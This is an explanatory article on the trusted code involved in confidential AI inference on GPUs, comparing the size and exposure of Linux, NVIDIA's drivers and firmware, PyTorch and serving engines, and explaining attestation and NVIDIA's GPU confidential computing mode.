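# Why GPU drivers and full operating systems make up most of the trusted code in AI inference

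## What has to be trusted when model weights sit on a GPU

A trained language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without its developer's permission or safeguards. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep such data secret from the owner of the machine that processes it. The hardware prevents software outside a protected region of memory from reading that region. Software inside the region can still read the data, so the data's owner has to trust that software. When a model runs on graphics processors (GPUs), the software inside usually includes the GPU vendor's driver and a complete Linux operating system.

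For example, a developer might rent a server with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs from a cloud company to run a model with 400 billion weights. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 400 GB. Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the developer splits the model across all eight GPUs, putting about 50 GB on each and leaving the rest for conversations in progress. A hospital sends patient notes to the model and gets summaries back. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025), a design guide for such services, calls the developer the model owner, the hospital the data owner and the cloud company the service provider. The model owner and data owner want to keep their secrets without trusting anyone else, and the service provider wants to be able to show that it cannot see those secrets.

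A developer with its own data centre is both model owner and service provider. It then has to protect the weights from its own staff and from anyone who has broken into its network.

### Why the weights have to be readable

Encryption protects the weights on the cloud company's disks and network, but not while the GPU is using them. To produce text, the GPU multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the weights, layer after layer, and ordinary arithmetic circuits need the unencrypted values. So the server decrypts the weights and keeps them in GPU memory in plaintext for as long as the model runs.

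Homomorphic encryption is the known way to avoid this. It lets a server compute directly on encrypted numbers, so that only the holder of the key can read the result, but it is slow. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran Llama 3 8B, a model with eight billion weights, on encrypted prompts and took 43 seconds to produce the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. The model usually needs about 16 gigabytes of memory. Encoding it for this kind of arithmetic would have raised that to 112 terabytes, but a compression method cut the requirement about a hundredfold. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later processed a prompt of 128 private tokens with the same model in 25.3 seconds on eight H100s, and in 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. Ordinary inference does that work in a small fraction of a second, and the largest models are much bigger, with hundreds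 of billions to a few trillion weights.

Speed aside, this would protect the hospital but not the developer, because in Jayashankar and colleagues' design the user encrypts the prompt while the server holds the weights in plaintext. Encrypting the weights as well would slow inference further. For now, a developer who wants to serve a large model has to let some machine hold the weights in plaintext.

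### Trusted for what, and against whom

The trusted computing base, or TCB, is all the hardware, firmware and software whose failure could break a stated security guarantee. A server therefore has one TCB for each guarantee someone wants from it.

For keeping the weights secret, the trusted computing base (TCB) includes everything that can read the weights in plaintext or obtain their decryption key. On a rented server, that means the serving engine (the program that batches requests and runs the model), its libraries, the GPU driver, the GPU firmware and the operating system. The TCB also includes the service that hands out the key.

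Protecting prompts requires trusting a different set of components, which depends largely on where the hospital's encryption ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two arrangements. In the first, the cloud company's front-end server decrypts each prompt and forwards it to the protected machine, so the front end is in the TCB for prompts even though it never handles the weights. In the second, only software inside the protected machine can decrypt the prompt, so the front end is not in the TCB. An application that writes prompts to a log file can also expose them without exposing the weights.

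Correct outputs need a third list of trusted components, since a component may be able to corrupt a computation that it cannot read. Homomorphic encryption is the clearest case. It keeps the hospital's prompt secret without any trust in the server's hardware or software, but Jayashankar and colleagues point out that it does not by itself stop a malicious server from returning a wrong answer. The server is therefore part of the TCB for the correctness of answers, though not for the secrecy of prompts.

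The definition of the TCB also has to specify the attacker. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who controls every machine outside the protected boundary, the cloud network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights. In their model, each party treats the other two as possible attackers. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* makes much the same assumption about the platform's administrators but excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through timing, power use and other by-products of computation. It also excludes denial of service, because the cloud company can always switch the server off. The same server has a larger TCB if the attacker can open the chassis and probe the wiring.

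### How the hardware shuts out the host

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-protected area. Software outside it, including the host's operating system, cannot read its memory. The host is the machine and the software that runs other people's virtual machines on it, mainly the hypervisor, which divides the hardware among them. The processor encrypts the TEE's memory with keys that the host never has, and detects attempts to tamper with it. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) is a TEE that holds a whole virtual machine, whose operating system is called the guest. NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing mode (GPU-CC) extends the protection to the GPU and encrypts the links that carry data to it.

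The remote developer still needs to know that the machine requesting the key is such a CVM and runs the agreed software. Attestation provides this evidence in a hardware-signed report that identifies the software loaded in a TEE. The steps below follow the reference design of Pattern Labs and Anthropic, with the GPU check described in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

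1. The developer builds the guest's disk image, from the operating system up to the serving engine, and records its measurements. These are cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if any part of the image changes.
2. The cloud company starts the CVM. As each piece of software loads, the machine hashes it.
3. The guest creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and requests an attestation report. The hardware puts the measurements and the public key into the report and signs it.
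4. A key management service checks the signature, compares the measurements with the developer's approved list and checks a second report from the GPU.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key for the weights so that only the guest's private key can open it, and sends it back through the host. The guest decrypts the weights, and the driver moves them to the GPUs.

The hospital can use the same report. Its software checks the measurements and then encrypts the patient notes with the guest's public key.

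### The guest stays inside

On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the developer has to trust both the host and the guest. A CVM takes the host and the hypervisor out of the TCB for secrecy, so the cloud company's administrators, and anyone who has stolen their passwords, can no longer easily get the weights. But a CVM still contains a full operating system with the privilege to read every page of the guest's memory, whereas a TEE built around a single process, such as Intel's older SGX, leaves the operating system outside the boundary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that treating the entire virtual machine as the TEE makes it simple to attach a GPU but adds the operating system and its services to the attack surface, the parts of a system that an attacker can reach and try to break. They warn that the TEE is endangered by a flaw in any backend software inside it, such as the Linux kernel,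 Docker (a tool for packaging and running applications), Docker's base images, or PyTorch, the library on which many models run.

An outside attacker can reach that software in several ways. The serving engine has to parse prompts from strangers. The guest also depends on the host for its network and disks, so a hostile host can send malformed replies to the guest's network clients. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention the programs that fetch keys, look up addresses and set up encrypted connections. Bad code can also arrive earlier, through a compromised supplier or build machine, and the developer then measures and approves it with the rest.

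Attestation identifies code but does not show that the code is free of flaws. If a guest has an exploitable bug in its OS kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, it still produces the measurements that the developer approved, and the key service releases the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack that exploits this limitation. The developer finds a vulnerability in last year's image and replaces the image, but forgets to remove the old measurements from the approved list. An attacker who controls the host can then start the old image, which passes attestation without any forgery, and use the vulnerability to steal the weights.

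NVIDIA sets the same trust boundary. It says a CVM protects against threats such as a host administrator who reads guest memory and a thief who copies unencrypted weights off a disk. The threats it lists as outside that protection include a malicious guest image and "vulnerable inference code inside the CVM".

### Why size matters, and where it misleads

The simplest argument for a small TCB is that more code contains more mistakes. Even small, heavily used and closely watched programs have a steady supply of them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research institute RAND, gives the example of OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encrypted connections, which had 21 reported high-severity vulnerabilities in nine years. The report also cites an earlier RAND finding that when an exploit developer discovers an unknown flaw, the median time before an outsider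 finds it too is five years. An AI developer facing a capable state should therefore assume that the attacker knows of several unpublished flaws in any large body of common software.

The second reason is auditing. A few people can read ten thousand lines of code closely and argue about each one, but they cannot do that for a full operating system, let alone repeat it with every update. Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program meets its specification, is even harder. It has succeeded on operating-system kernels with thousands of lines, while Linux has tens of millions.

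Still, line count is only a rough measure of risk. Much of Linux is drivers for hardware the server does not have, and code that never loads cannot leak anything. A short parser that reads hostile input may pose more risk than a huge mathematics library that only receives well-formed matrices. Risk also depends on privilege, because a bug in the OS kernel exposes everything in the guest, while a bug in a confined helper program may expose nothing.

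Even a small piece of code can expose the weights. RAND gives the example of a function that returns a single weight by its position in the file. It could be a few lines long and free of bugs, and anyone allowed to call it repeatedly could still copy the whole model. Some failures don't require a flaw in the code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that if the developer keeps its key in the cloud company's key service, an attacker with the developer's administrator account can edit one access rule and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. The size of the trusted code is best treated as a rough guide to how much has to work correctly and whether anyone could check that it does.

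### What RAND asks of the code in a TEE

RAND sorts defences into five security levels according to the attacker they should stop. A system at SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading state-backed hackers, and one at SL5 could plausibly thwart most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise the confidential computing requirements for both levels in three points. The TEE must resist physical attack. The weights must be encrypted with a key generated and stored inside the TEE. The code in the TEE must be prespecified, audited and signed, and the audit must establish that the code does not leak the weights. The two publications are not wholly independent, because Dan Lahav, who heads Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), co-wrote the RAND report.

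The summary matches the SL4 text but is less strict about what the code may output. RAND wants the TEE to run only "prespecified and audited signed code" that decrypts the weights, performs inference and outputs nothing except the model's response. Both publications call for confidential computing only "when available", and in mid-2024 RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production on GPUs. The rule about keys also rules out the five steps above, where an outside service holds the key.

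RAND's SL4 list calls for the code that a TEE runs to be audited. In a CVM, that code is the entire guest, so the audit has to cover the OS kernel, the GPU driver and the serving engine, along with their libraries. RAND sets no limit on the amount of code and does not forbid Linux. Any developer can specify and sign such an image today, but auditing it is harder. RAND largely acknowledges this elsewhere in the list, saying that popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail a strict review because of their many dependencies, and that GPUs are a "particularly large gap" in the source-code auditing of hardware. SL4 also inherits a rule from SL3 that code that accesses the weights should use as little outside code as possible.

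At SL5, RAND expects production models to run in devices modelled on hardware security modules, the sealed boxes in which banks and certificate authorities keep keys that must never leave. The weights would exist only inside the device, which would support inference and limited fine-tuning. The hardware itself would enforce those limits, so a signature on the software would no longer be enough. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and called SL5 "currently not possible".

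The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group, has since begun turning that level into requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, confines the weights to "Weight Enclaves" that contain only the minimum of necessary software, all of it tested and signed. It also calls for the accelerator to protect its memory even when the machine around it is compromised. Commercial hardware falls short of this. According to the draft, NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depend on a TEE in the CPU for memory isolation and code verification, which leaves the guest operating system in the TCB for the weights, and commercial threat models still exclude physical attacks.

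## How much code that is, layer by layer

NVIDIA's reference design for serving a model inside a CVM shows which software must be trusted. Its *Architecture Summary* requires any component that can access unencrypted weights, prompts, responses or intermediate results to be inside the attested boundary. According to *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, the model owner supplies a guest image with an inference server, a start-up program, an attestation client and a minimal runtime. In the reference implementation, the guest runs a locked-down version of Ubuntu, a common Linux distribution. The host's own Linux and hypervisor are outside the boundary.

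OVMF is the virtual firmware that starts the guest, much as a BIOS starts a PC. NVIDIA lists it among the host's launch tools, but it runs inside the guest. It belongs in the TCB even though it finishes most of its work before the weights arrive, because a corrupted OVMF could load a corrupted OS kernel. Weidinger (2025), in *Improving Confidential Computing with seL4*, warns that the complex firmware and bootloader inside a CVM are a big attack surface.

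The GPU driver consists of a kernel-mode driver, a user-mode driver and firmware on the GPU. The kernel-mode driver runs with the OS kernel's privileges, and confidential computing works only with the version whose source code NVIDIA publishes. The serving engine loads the user-mode driver into its own process, along with the CUDA libraries for GPU computing. Both the user-mode driver and the firmware are closed-source. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025) had to intercept messages between the driver and the GPU's internal processors and compare them with NVIDIA's patents to find out how GPU confidential computing works. They still could not establish which processor does some of the security work.

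NVIDIA signs the firmware, and the GPU runs it only if the signature is valid. On the H100, the kernel-mode driver sends the main firmware images to a small security processor, which checks their signatures before starting them. For the software in the guest, the developer relies on the measurements that the key service checks. Canonical signs Ubuntu's packages, which helps the developer build the guest image from genuine ones.

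The serving engine often arrives as a container image, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. vLLM (2026) describes building the project's own image in stages, with the CUDA toolchain at the bottom, then vLLM's compiled packages, then their runtime dependencies. A guest that runs such an image also needs container tools, which usually have administrator rights.

| Layer | Typical component | Source code | Who vouches for it | Can it read the weights? |
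|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | OVMF | Open | Developer, by measurement | Indirectly, by altering the OS kernel it loads |
| Guest operating system | Ubuntu | Mostly open | Canonical signs packages; developer measures the image | Yes |
| Kernel-mode driver | NVIDIA's open kernel modules | Open | Developer, by measurement | Yes |
| User-mode driver and CUDA libraries | NVIDIA's binaries | Mostly closed | Developer, by measurement | Yes |
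| GPU firmware | GSP and security-processor images | Closed | NVIDIA signs; the GPU checks | Yes, because it sits inside the GPU's trust boundary |
| Container tools | Docker or similar | Mostly open | Developer, by measurement | Yes, with administrator rights |
| Serving engine | vLLM or SGLang, with PyTorch | Open | Developer, by measurement | Yes |
| Attestation client | NVIDIA's nvTrust tools | Open | Developer, by measurement | Yes, if it receives the key |

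The key service and the CPU maker's firmware are also in the TCB, but they run outside the guest.

### Counting the open layers

Linux is the largest item, and its measured size depends on the counting tool. In *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, the blogger sk ran four tools on the same test version of the Linux 7.2 source in June 2026. Counting every line in every file gave 43.2 million. The three tools that exclude blank lines and comments gave 30.5, 32.4 and 32.5 million. The lowest count came from cloc, the most widely cited of them, which by default skips about two million lines in files that describe hardware boards.

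Line counts from different tools can make Linux appear to shrink. *Linux kernel source expands beyond 40 million lines* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) gives 40.06 million lines for a test version of Linux 6.14. *Modern AMD Graphics Driver Surpasses Six Million Lines Of Code* (LinuxBot) relays a count of 39.2 million for the later version 7.0. But sk, using the same tools throughout, found that Linux grew by about 563,000 lines between version 7.1 and the first test version of 7.2.

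Some of what the tools count as code is not part of a program. The 32.4 million lines include 1.7 million lines of board descriptions, 623,000 of documentation and 607,000 of JSON data. C source files account for 19.6 million lines and C header files, which mostly hold definitions, for 8.4 million.

The evidence on NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver is weaker. *NVIDIA Open GPU Kernel Modules Comprehensive Source Code Analysis*, a blog post, puts the code that NVIDIA open-sourced in May 2022 at over 935,000 lines. Anyone can recount the lines because the source is public, and the current count could be quite different.

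PyTorch is about as large. OpenNN's *Source lines of code* counts 834,319 lines of C and C++ in PyTorch 2.12.0, or 920,576 with GPU code. OpenNN makes a competing library and has a reason to stress PyTorch's size, but it names its tool and the directories it counted. The count leaves out PyTorch's Python code, its tests and all third-party dependencies, so the figure understates the size of the whole library.

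Codeego's *Economical and Technical Assessment* (2026), a commercial code review, counts 785,645 lines of Python in vLLM at the end of April 2026. It also counts 256,108 lines of tests, which a production server does not need. SGLang, the other common open engine, is smaller. *Mini-SGLang* (2025), from LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, puts SGLang's Python code at nearly 300,000 lines.

### The closed layers

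Much of NVIDIA's firmware runs on the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small control processor inside the GPU. Without the source code, outsiders can measure only the size of the firmware files. threedots.ovh's *NVIDIA GSP Firmware* (2021) found a 34 MB file, with code for four groups of GPUs, in a June 2021 driver. In the later release 515.43.04, threedots.ovh found 39 MB. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* reports a 62 MB set of images for several GPU generations. A given server loads only part of that. According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the driver ships separate files, each named after one GPU architecture and covering one or more of them.

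The GSP file is only part of the firmware. *gpu: nova-core* (Courbot, 2025), a patch series for a new open Linux driver, describes how an older GPU generation, Ampere, starts up. The driver first loads a program called Booter onto the GPU's security processor. Booter then loads a bootloader onto the GSP before the main GSP firmware starts. The H100 uses a different sequence but also loads more than one signed image.

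These megabytes can't be reliably converted into lines of code, because a compiled file mixes instructions with tables and other data, and the compiler can turn one source line into many instructions or none. The firmware still matters to the count because NVIDIA has split its driver into a part that runs on the CPU and a part that runs on the GSP, and the 935,000 open lines cover only the CPU part. If NVIDIA moved another 100,000 lines into the firmware, the published count would fall by 100,000, but the TCB would be no smaller and would be harder to inspect.

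The user-mode driver has no public line count for the same reason, but AMD publishes its counterpart, ROCm, which gives an idea of the scale. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) counts 397,151 lines in the parts of ROCm that its baseline system has to trust. Almost half of those lines are in HIP, the library through which programs use the GPU, and the rest are in the runtime code beneath it.

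That excludes the compiler, which turns source code into GPU kernels, the programs a GPU runs. Mai and colleagues put AMD's compiler toolchain at about two million lines. A developer can run the compiler elsewhere and ship only its output, but then has to trust the machine that ran it. Some engines also compile GPU kernels while serving, which means a compiler runs inside the guest, next to the weights. LMSYS, for instance, describes just-in-time compilation as a feature of Mini-SGLang, a small version of SGLang.

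### Several sizes for AMD's driver

AMD's kernel-mode driver is entirely open and ships as part of Linux, yet honest counts of its code differ widely. Mai and colleagues say in their introduction that the driver for one graphics card, the RX 6900 XT, has two million lines, but their detailed list of trusted code gives only 607,689 for the same card. Two years later, Metzger, Markettos and colleagues wrote in *Deprivileging Low-Level GPU Drivers Efficiently with User-Space Processes and CHERI Compartments* that one Linux GPU driver has more than three million lines. They do not name it, but it is likely AMD's, the largest driver in Linux. By June 2026, sk was counting 6.35 million lines in AMD's driver.

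Most of the gap comes from header files. *The Linux Kernel's Colossus* (2026), a blog post by Ferramentas Linux, divides six million lines into about 4.4 million lines of headers and 1.6 million lines of C. According to the post, AMD's internal tools generate these headers from the hardware specification. The headers mostly name registers, the numbered control points through which a driver operates the chip. Names the driver never uses add nothing to the compiled program.

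The counting tool scc gives a rough measure of how much logic headers hold, because it counts branches, the points where a program can take either of two paths, as well as lines. In sk's results for the whole of Linux, C source files have about 13 branches per hundred lines, and header files have fewer than one. An auditor can skim a long list of register addresses, but not 4.4 million lines of ordinary code. The headers still belong in the TCB because a wrong address can cause a fault, but they inflate its apparent size.

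Without the headers, AMD's driver is roughly a quarter of its full size, and the remaining 1.6 million lines still support many generations of hardware. Mai and colleagues counted about 600,000 lines. Much of the difference is because they counted only the parts essential to their card, but they also used an earlier, smaller version of the driver.

They applied the same approach to the rest of the system, and theirs is the best like-for-like count of a GPU stack. They used one tool and one machine, and left out hardware support that the machine does not need:

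| Trusted code, AMD RX 6900 XT | Lines | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Linux 5.17, core functions for x86 processors | 844,993 | 44.5% |
| Kernel-mode driver and its shared graphics libraries | 658,526 | 34.6% |
| User-side driver software (ROCm) | 397,151 | 20.9% |
| Total | 1,900,670 | 100% |

By this count, GPU software makes up 56% of the trusted code, more than the operating system it runs on. Honeycomb's own trusted code is 18 times smaller than the Linux and kernel-mode driver rows combined and 23 times smaller than the full total, so the ratio depends on the baseline. The count excludes application-level software such as PyTorch and a serving engine, which an AI server also has to trust.

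### The sum for an NVIDIA server

The next table adds those two layers and gives two totals for an NVIDIA server. The first includes each project's whole source tree. The second includes only the code that one server plausibly needs, using Mai and colleagues' count for the core of Linux and excluding vLLM's tests.

| Layer | Whole source tree | Share | Code for one server | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
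| Linux (7.2 in 2026; core of 5.17) | 32,359,896 | 92.5% | 844,993 | 26.2% |
| NVIDIA kernel-mode driver (2022) | 935,000 | 2.7% | 935,000 | 28.9% |
| PyTorch 2.12.0, native code | 920,576 | 2.6% | 920,576 | 28.5% |
| vLLM, Python code (April 2026) | 785,645 | 2.2% | 529,537 | 16.4% |
| Total | 35,001,117 | 100% | 3,230,106 | 100% |

The totals are approximate because the figures come from different years and different tools. Neither includes OVMF, the container tools, the attestation client, Ubuntu's ordinary programs, the Python interpreter or any of NVIDIA's closed-source code.

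Counting whole source trees, Linux is far larger than everything else, and together with the kernel-mode driver it makes up 95% of the lines. But this count includes code for all the hardware that Linux supports, even code that an NVIDIA server never runs, such as AMD's GPU driver, which is larger than NVIDIA's open driver, PyTorch and vLLM combined.

For one server, Linux and the NVIDIA driver make up 55% of the code, and PyTorch and vLLM make up the other 45%. That majority is narrow and depends on the assumptions. The NVIDIA figure covers several generations of GPU. If a driver trimmed to one card were as large as the AMD driver in Mai and colleagues' count, the share for Linux and the driver would fall to 51%. If NVIDIA's closed user-mode software were about as large as ROCm, adding it to the original driver figure would raise the share to 60%.

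Replacing the vLLM engine with SGLang raises the original 55% to 59%. Mini-SGLang, which has about 5,000 lines of Python, raises it to 66%. When LMSYS replayed 1,000 requests to a model with 32 billion weights on four H200 GPUs, Mini-SGLang performed almost identically to the full SGLang. However, LMSYS had switched off SGLang's reuse of earlier prompts for that test, and Mini-SGLang supports far fewer models and features. Even so, the size of the engine seems to be largely a matter of choice, because a developer who serves one model could do without most of it. PyTorch is harder to remove, and with Mini-SGLang it accounts for nearly all of the remaining 34%.

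The driver and Linux clearly dominate in a count of whole source trees. In a count of only the code that one server needs, which leaves out unused hardware support, they are only modestly larger than the serving engine and PyTorch. The engine and PyTorch could well be larger if that count also included PyTorch's Python code and the many packages that the engine installs.

Every version of the total is far larger than seL4, a small, formally verified OS kernel. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024), a paper on checking encrypted computation with ordinary hardware, puts seL4 at tens of thousands of lines. It puts Xen, a small hypervisor, and Coreboot, a minimal BIOS, at 200,000 lines each, and the trusted code of Amazon's Linux-based Nitro Enclaves in the millions. If seL4 had 50,000 lines, the one-server total would be 65 times as large, and the core of Linux alone would be 17 times as large.

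The comparison somewhat overstates seL4's advantage, because seL4 leaves device drivers, file systems and networking to separate programs, and a working server would need many of them. Bugs in those programs would be less dangerous than bugs in Linux, since each program has only the access it has been given. But any program that handles the unencrypted weights would still be in the TCB, however small the OS kernel is.

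### What loads and what an attacker can reach

An intruder can exploit a flawed line of source code only if it ends up in the compiled system, the guest loads it, and someone can make it run. Each condition rules out a large part of Linux. The builder's configuration leaves out code for other processors, and much of the rest is in modules that load only when the matching hardware is present. An image builder can also delete modules the server doesn't need. Otherwise, an intruder who has gained administrator rights may be able to load a vulnerable one deliberately.

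NVIDIA's driver, PyTorch and vLLM also contain code that an inference server doesn't need. One of the driver's five modules, nvidia-modeset, controls displays, which a GPU server normally doesn't have. More than a third of PyTorch's lines of native code are in the directory that connects the library to Python and computes gradients, which are needed for training but not inference. One directory in vLLM holds about 290 model implementations, according to Factory's *vLLM*, an automatically generated guide to the code. A server that runs a single model uses only one of these implementations, plus any code it shares with the others.

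The attacker's access determines which of the remaining code is exposed. Someone who sends prompts reaches the engine first, through the parts that receive requests, split text into tokens and schedule the work. A hostile host reaches OVMF and Linux's drivers for virtual disks and network cards. It can also tamper with the traffic between the CPU and the GPU, so the GPU driver has to handle that traffic safely. An attacker who already controls an ordinary program in the guest can call both Linux and the kernel-mode driver directly, and a flaw in either could give the attacker control of the whole guest.

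The serving engine handles the weights, so an attacker who takes it over can read them without that kind of privilege or any flaw in Linux or the driver. Most of vLLM is written in Python, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C, the main language of Linux and GPU drivers. But Python doesn't stop a program from sending data to the wrong place.

Unused code still adds work when the developer updates the guest. Linux adds more than half a million lines in a release cycle, and someone has to decide which changes affect the server before approving new measurements. Most of the new code is hardware support that a GPU server will never load, but the builder has to identify and exclude it each time.

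## What the GPU driver does during inference, and what it can reach

A GPU cannot open a file or accept a prompt on its own, so software in the guest has to prepare the GPU's memory, move the weights into it and send it commands for every token. NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver starts the GPU and reserves its memory, and the user-mode driver turns the serving engine's requests into GPU commands. The unified-memory driver, which runs with the OS kernel's privileges like the kernel-mode driver, manages a set of memory addresses shared by the CPU and GPU.

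The path is simplest with GPU-CC off. In the earlier example of a model split across eight GPUs, each GPU must receive about 50 GB of weights.

### From the disk to the GPU's memory

The serving engine, or a loader that runs before it, first gets the key and decrypts the weights into the guest's ordinary memory. This step involves no GPU software, but the OS kernel can read all of that memory. If Linux itself decrypts the disk, it may also keep plaintext in its cache of recently read files. A flaw in the OS kernel can therefore expose the weights before any of them reach the GPU.

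Next, the engine requests GPU memory. The user-mode driver passes this request to the kernel-mode driver, which finds free memory and has the GPU erase it after use. If the kernel-mode driver gave the same memory to two programs, or didn't have it erased after use, one program could read another's weights.

The GPU also needs page tables, which translate the addresses programs use into physical locations. The unified-memory driver writes entries in these tables by sending commands to a copy engine, a part of the GPU that moves data. The tables determine which memory each GPU program can access, and an entry can point to the computer's main memory as well as the GPU's. A wrong entry could let a GPU kernel read another program's data or, with GPU-CC off, parts of the guest's memory unrelated to the model.

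The weights can now be copied to the GPU. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, recorded the commands that the user-mode driver sent to an NVIDIA A40, an older GPU. When copying less than 24 KiB to the GPU, the driver put the data inside the command. For larger copies, which would include the weights, it gave a copy engine the source and destination addresses. A flaw in the user-mode driver could send data to the wrong address, but only within the memory that the page tables let its process access, which includes the weights.

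The user-mode driver also copies the compiled GPU kernels into GPU memory. An attacker who altered a kernel during this copy could change the model's answers or make the GPU write weights into a buffer that normally holds output.

### From a prompt to a token

Before the engine can submit work, it needs a channel, which is a queue of commands with its own state on the GPU. According to *VUDA* (2026), a paper on sharing a GPU between graphics and computing, the user-mode driver requests channels from the kernel-mode driver, which adds them to the lists from which the GPU schedules work. A flaw in this step could attach a channel to the wrong program's memory.

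When the hospital's prompt arrives, the engine splits it into tokens and launches GPU kernels for each layer of the model. Yan and colleagues traced how such commands reach the GPU:

1. The user-mode driver writes the commands into a buffer.
2. It adds the buffer's address and length to the channel's queue and moves a pointer forward.
3. It writes the channel's number to a "doorbell", a register that tells the GPU that work is waiting.
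4. The GPU fetches the commands and passes them to its compute units or copy engines. A final command writes an agreed value to memory, so the program can tell that the work has finished.

A small copy then brings the chosen token's number back to the CPU, and the engine turns it into text.

The kernel-mode driver takes no part in these four steps. It gives the process access to the doorbell once, and the process then writes to the doorbell directly, which avoids switching into the OS kernel for every submission. To see the commands, Yan and colleagues had to modify the kernel-mode driver so that each doorbell write triggered a hardware trap. They also put their own commands into the queue without going through CUDA, and the GPU ran them. An attacker who controls the serving engine's process could do the same. Since the kernel-mode driver does not inspect the commands, the only barriers are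 the page tables and channels that it and the unified-memory driver set up earlier.

Both privileged drivers become involved again when the GPU faults. If a GPU kernel uses an address with no valid page-table entry, the GPU records a fault and interrupts the CPU. The unified-memory driver reads the record and may supply the missing page so that the GPU can retry the access. For faults from other parts of the GPU, such as the copy engines, the kernel-mode driver fetches the record for the unified-memory driver. A program can cause faults deliberately, and the code that handles them runs with the OS kernel's privileges, so a flaw in that code could give an attacker control of the whole guest.

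### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

With GPU-CC off, the host can bypass all this. The CPU reaches a GPU's control registers and memory through windows in its own address space. A driver on the host can still use these windows after the host has assigned the GPU to a guest (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*). GPU-CC has to close them and protect everything that crosses the PCIe link between the CPU and GPU.

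The most detailed outside account of how it does so is the later version of that work, which Gu and colleagues, of IBM Research and Ohio State University, presented at the MLSys conference in 2026. On a server with AMD processors and eight H100s, they assigned one GPU to a CVM. They tested two guests, with driver versions 550 and 570, and added logging to the open kernel-mode and unified-memory drivers. To watch the closed user-mode driver, they loaded a modified copy of OpenSSL, the encryption library it uses. From the host, they scanned the GPU's registers and dumped the memory it shares with the guest, as an attacker could.

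Three small processors inside the GPU do most of the security work. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) checks firmware at start-up. The GSP manages the chip and negotiates keys. The Secure Processor (SEC2) checks and decrypts commands and erases memory. On the H100, they start as follows:

1. The FSP's built-in boot code checks the FSP's own firmware. On some boards a separate security chip checks it too.
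2. The kernel-mode driver takes two GSP images from its own files, places them in unprotected memory and tells the FSP where to find the first one.
3. The FSP copies in the first image, a small loader, and checks NVIDIA's signature before letting it run.
4. The loader copies in the main GSP firmware, checks it and starts it.
5. The GSP starts SEC2, according to an NVIDIA engineer. This handover happens inside the chip, where Gu and colleagues could not observe it.

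A compromised kernel-mode driver can therefore prevent the GPU from starting, but it cannot substitute its own firmware.

The kernel-mode driver and the GSP then set up a shared secret using SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. On the H100, they derive 44 session keys from it. Six protect messages to and from the GSP, six protect data and commands for SEC2, and 32 protect transfers by the eight logical copy engines. Each copy engine has four keys, one per direction for kernel-mode software and one per direction for user-mode software. The user-mode driver gets its keys from the kernel-mode driver. All channels on a copy engine share its keys, so a second GPU program in the same guest may hold the same keys as the serving engine.

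GPU-CC also divides the GPU's memory. Most of it becomes the compute protected region, which holds the weights, prompts and GPU kernels in plaintext. Firewalls block the host from accessing this region. A copy engine must encrypt anything it moves from the region to unprotected memory, and once a compute unit has accessed the region, it can no longer access anything outside it. NVIDIA relies on access control to protect this region because its threat model excludes an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the memory.

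Gu and colleagues tested the firewall around the control registers by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register window. With GPU-CC on, 99.78% returned zero, and only 1,042 returned something other than zero or an error code. NVIDIA has not published what most of its registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether the visible ones are harmless.

### Checking the GPU before use

The CPU's attestation report covers the guest, including its driver, but does not show whether the GPU is genuine. Each GPU therefore signs its own attestation report, using a key it derives during start-up from measurements of its firmware and a secret identity key fixed at manufacture. The GPU's report contains 64 records, with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, and identifies the driver and firmware versions.

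A verifier in the guest checks the signature, uses an NVIDIA service to find out whether any certificate has been revoked, and compares the records with reference values that NVIDIA publishes. The kernel-mode driver supplies three of the five certificates in the chain, including the root certificate on which the rest depend. The verifier replaces that root with its own copy, so a compromised driver cannot supply a false one.

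The guest controls the final gate. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025), the driver sets a "ready" state to track whether the system has passed attestation. If an attacker controlled the guest, the local check would provide little assurance. The remote key service's check of the GPU's report is stronger because the guest cannot forge the signature.

### How the weights cross in encrypted form

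The GPU still cannot read the guest's private memory. On AMD processors, for example, the hardware checks each device's memory accesses and blocks any that target a guest's private pages, according to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026). The driver therefore uses bounce buffers, areas of shared memory that the guest, the GPU and the host can all read. The guest encrypts a piece of the weights with AES-GCM, which adds a tag that reveals tampering, and puts it in a buffer. A copy engine fetches the piece, checks the tag and decrypts the piece into the protected region. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that both ends also count messages, so the receiver rejects an old message if the host sends it again.

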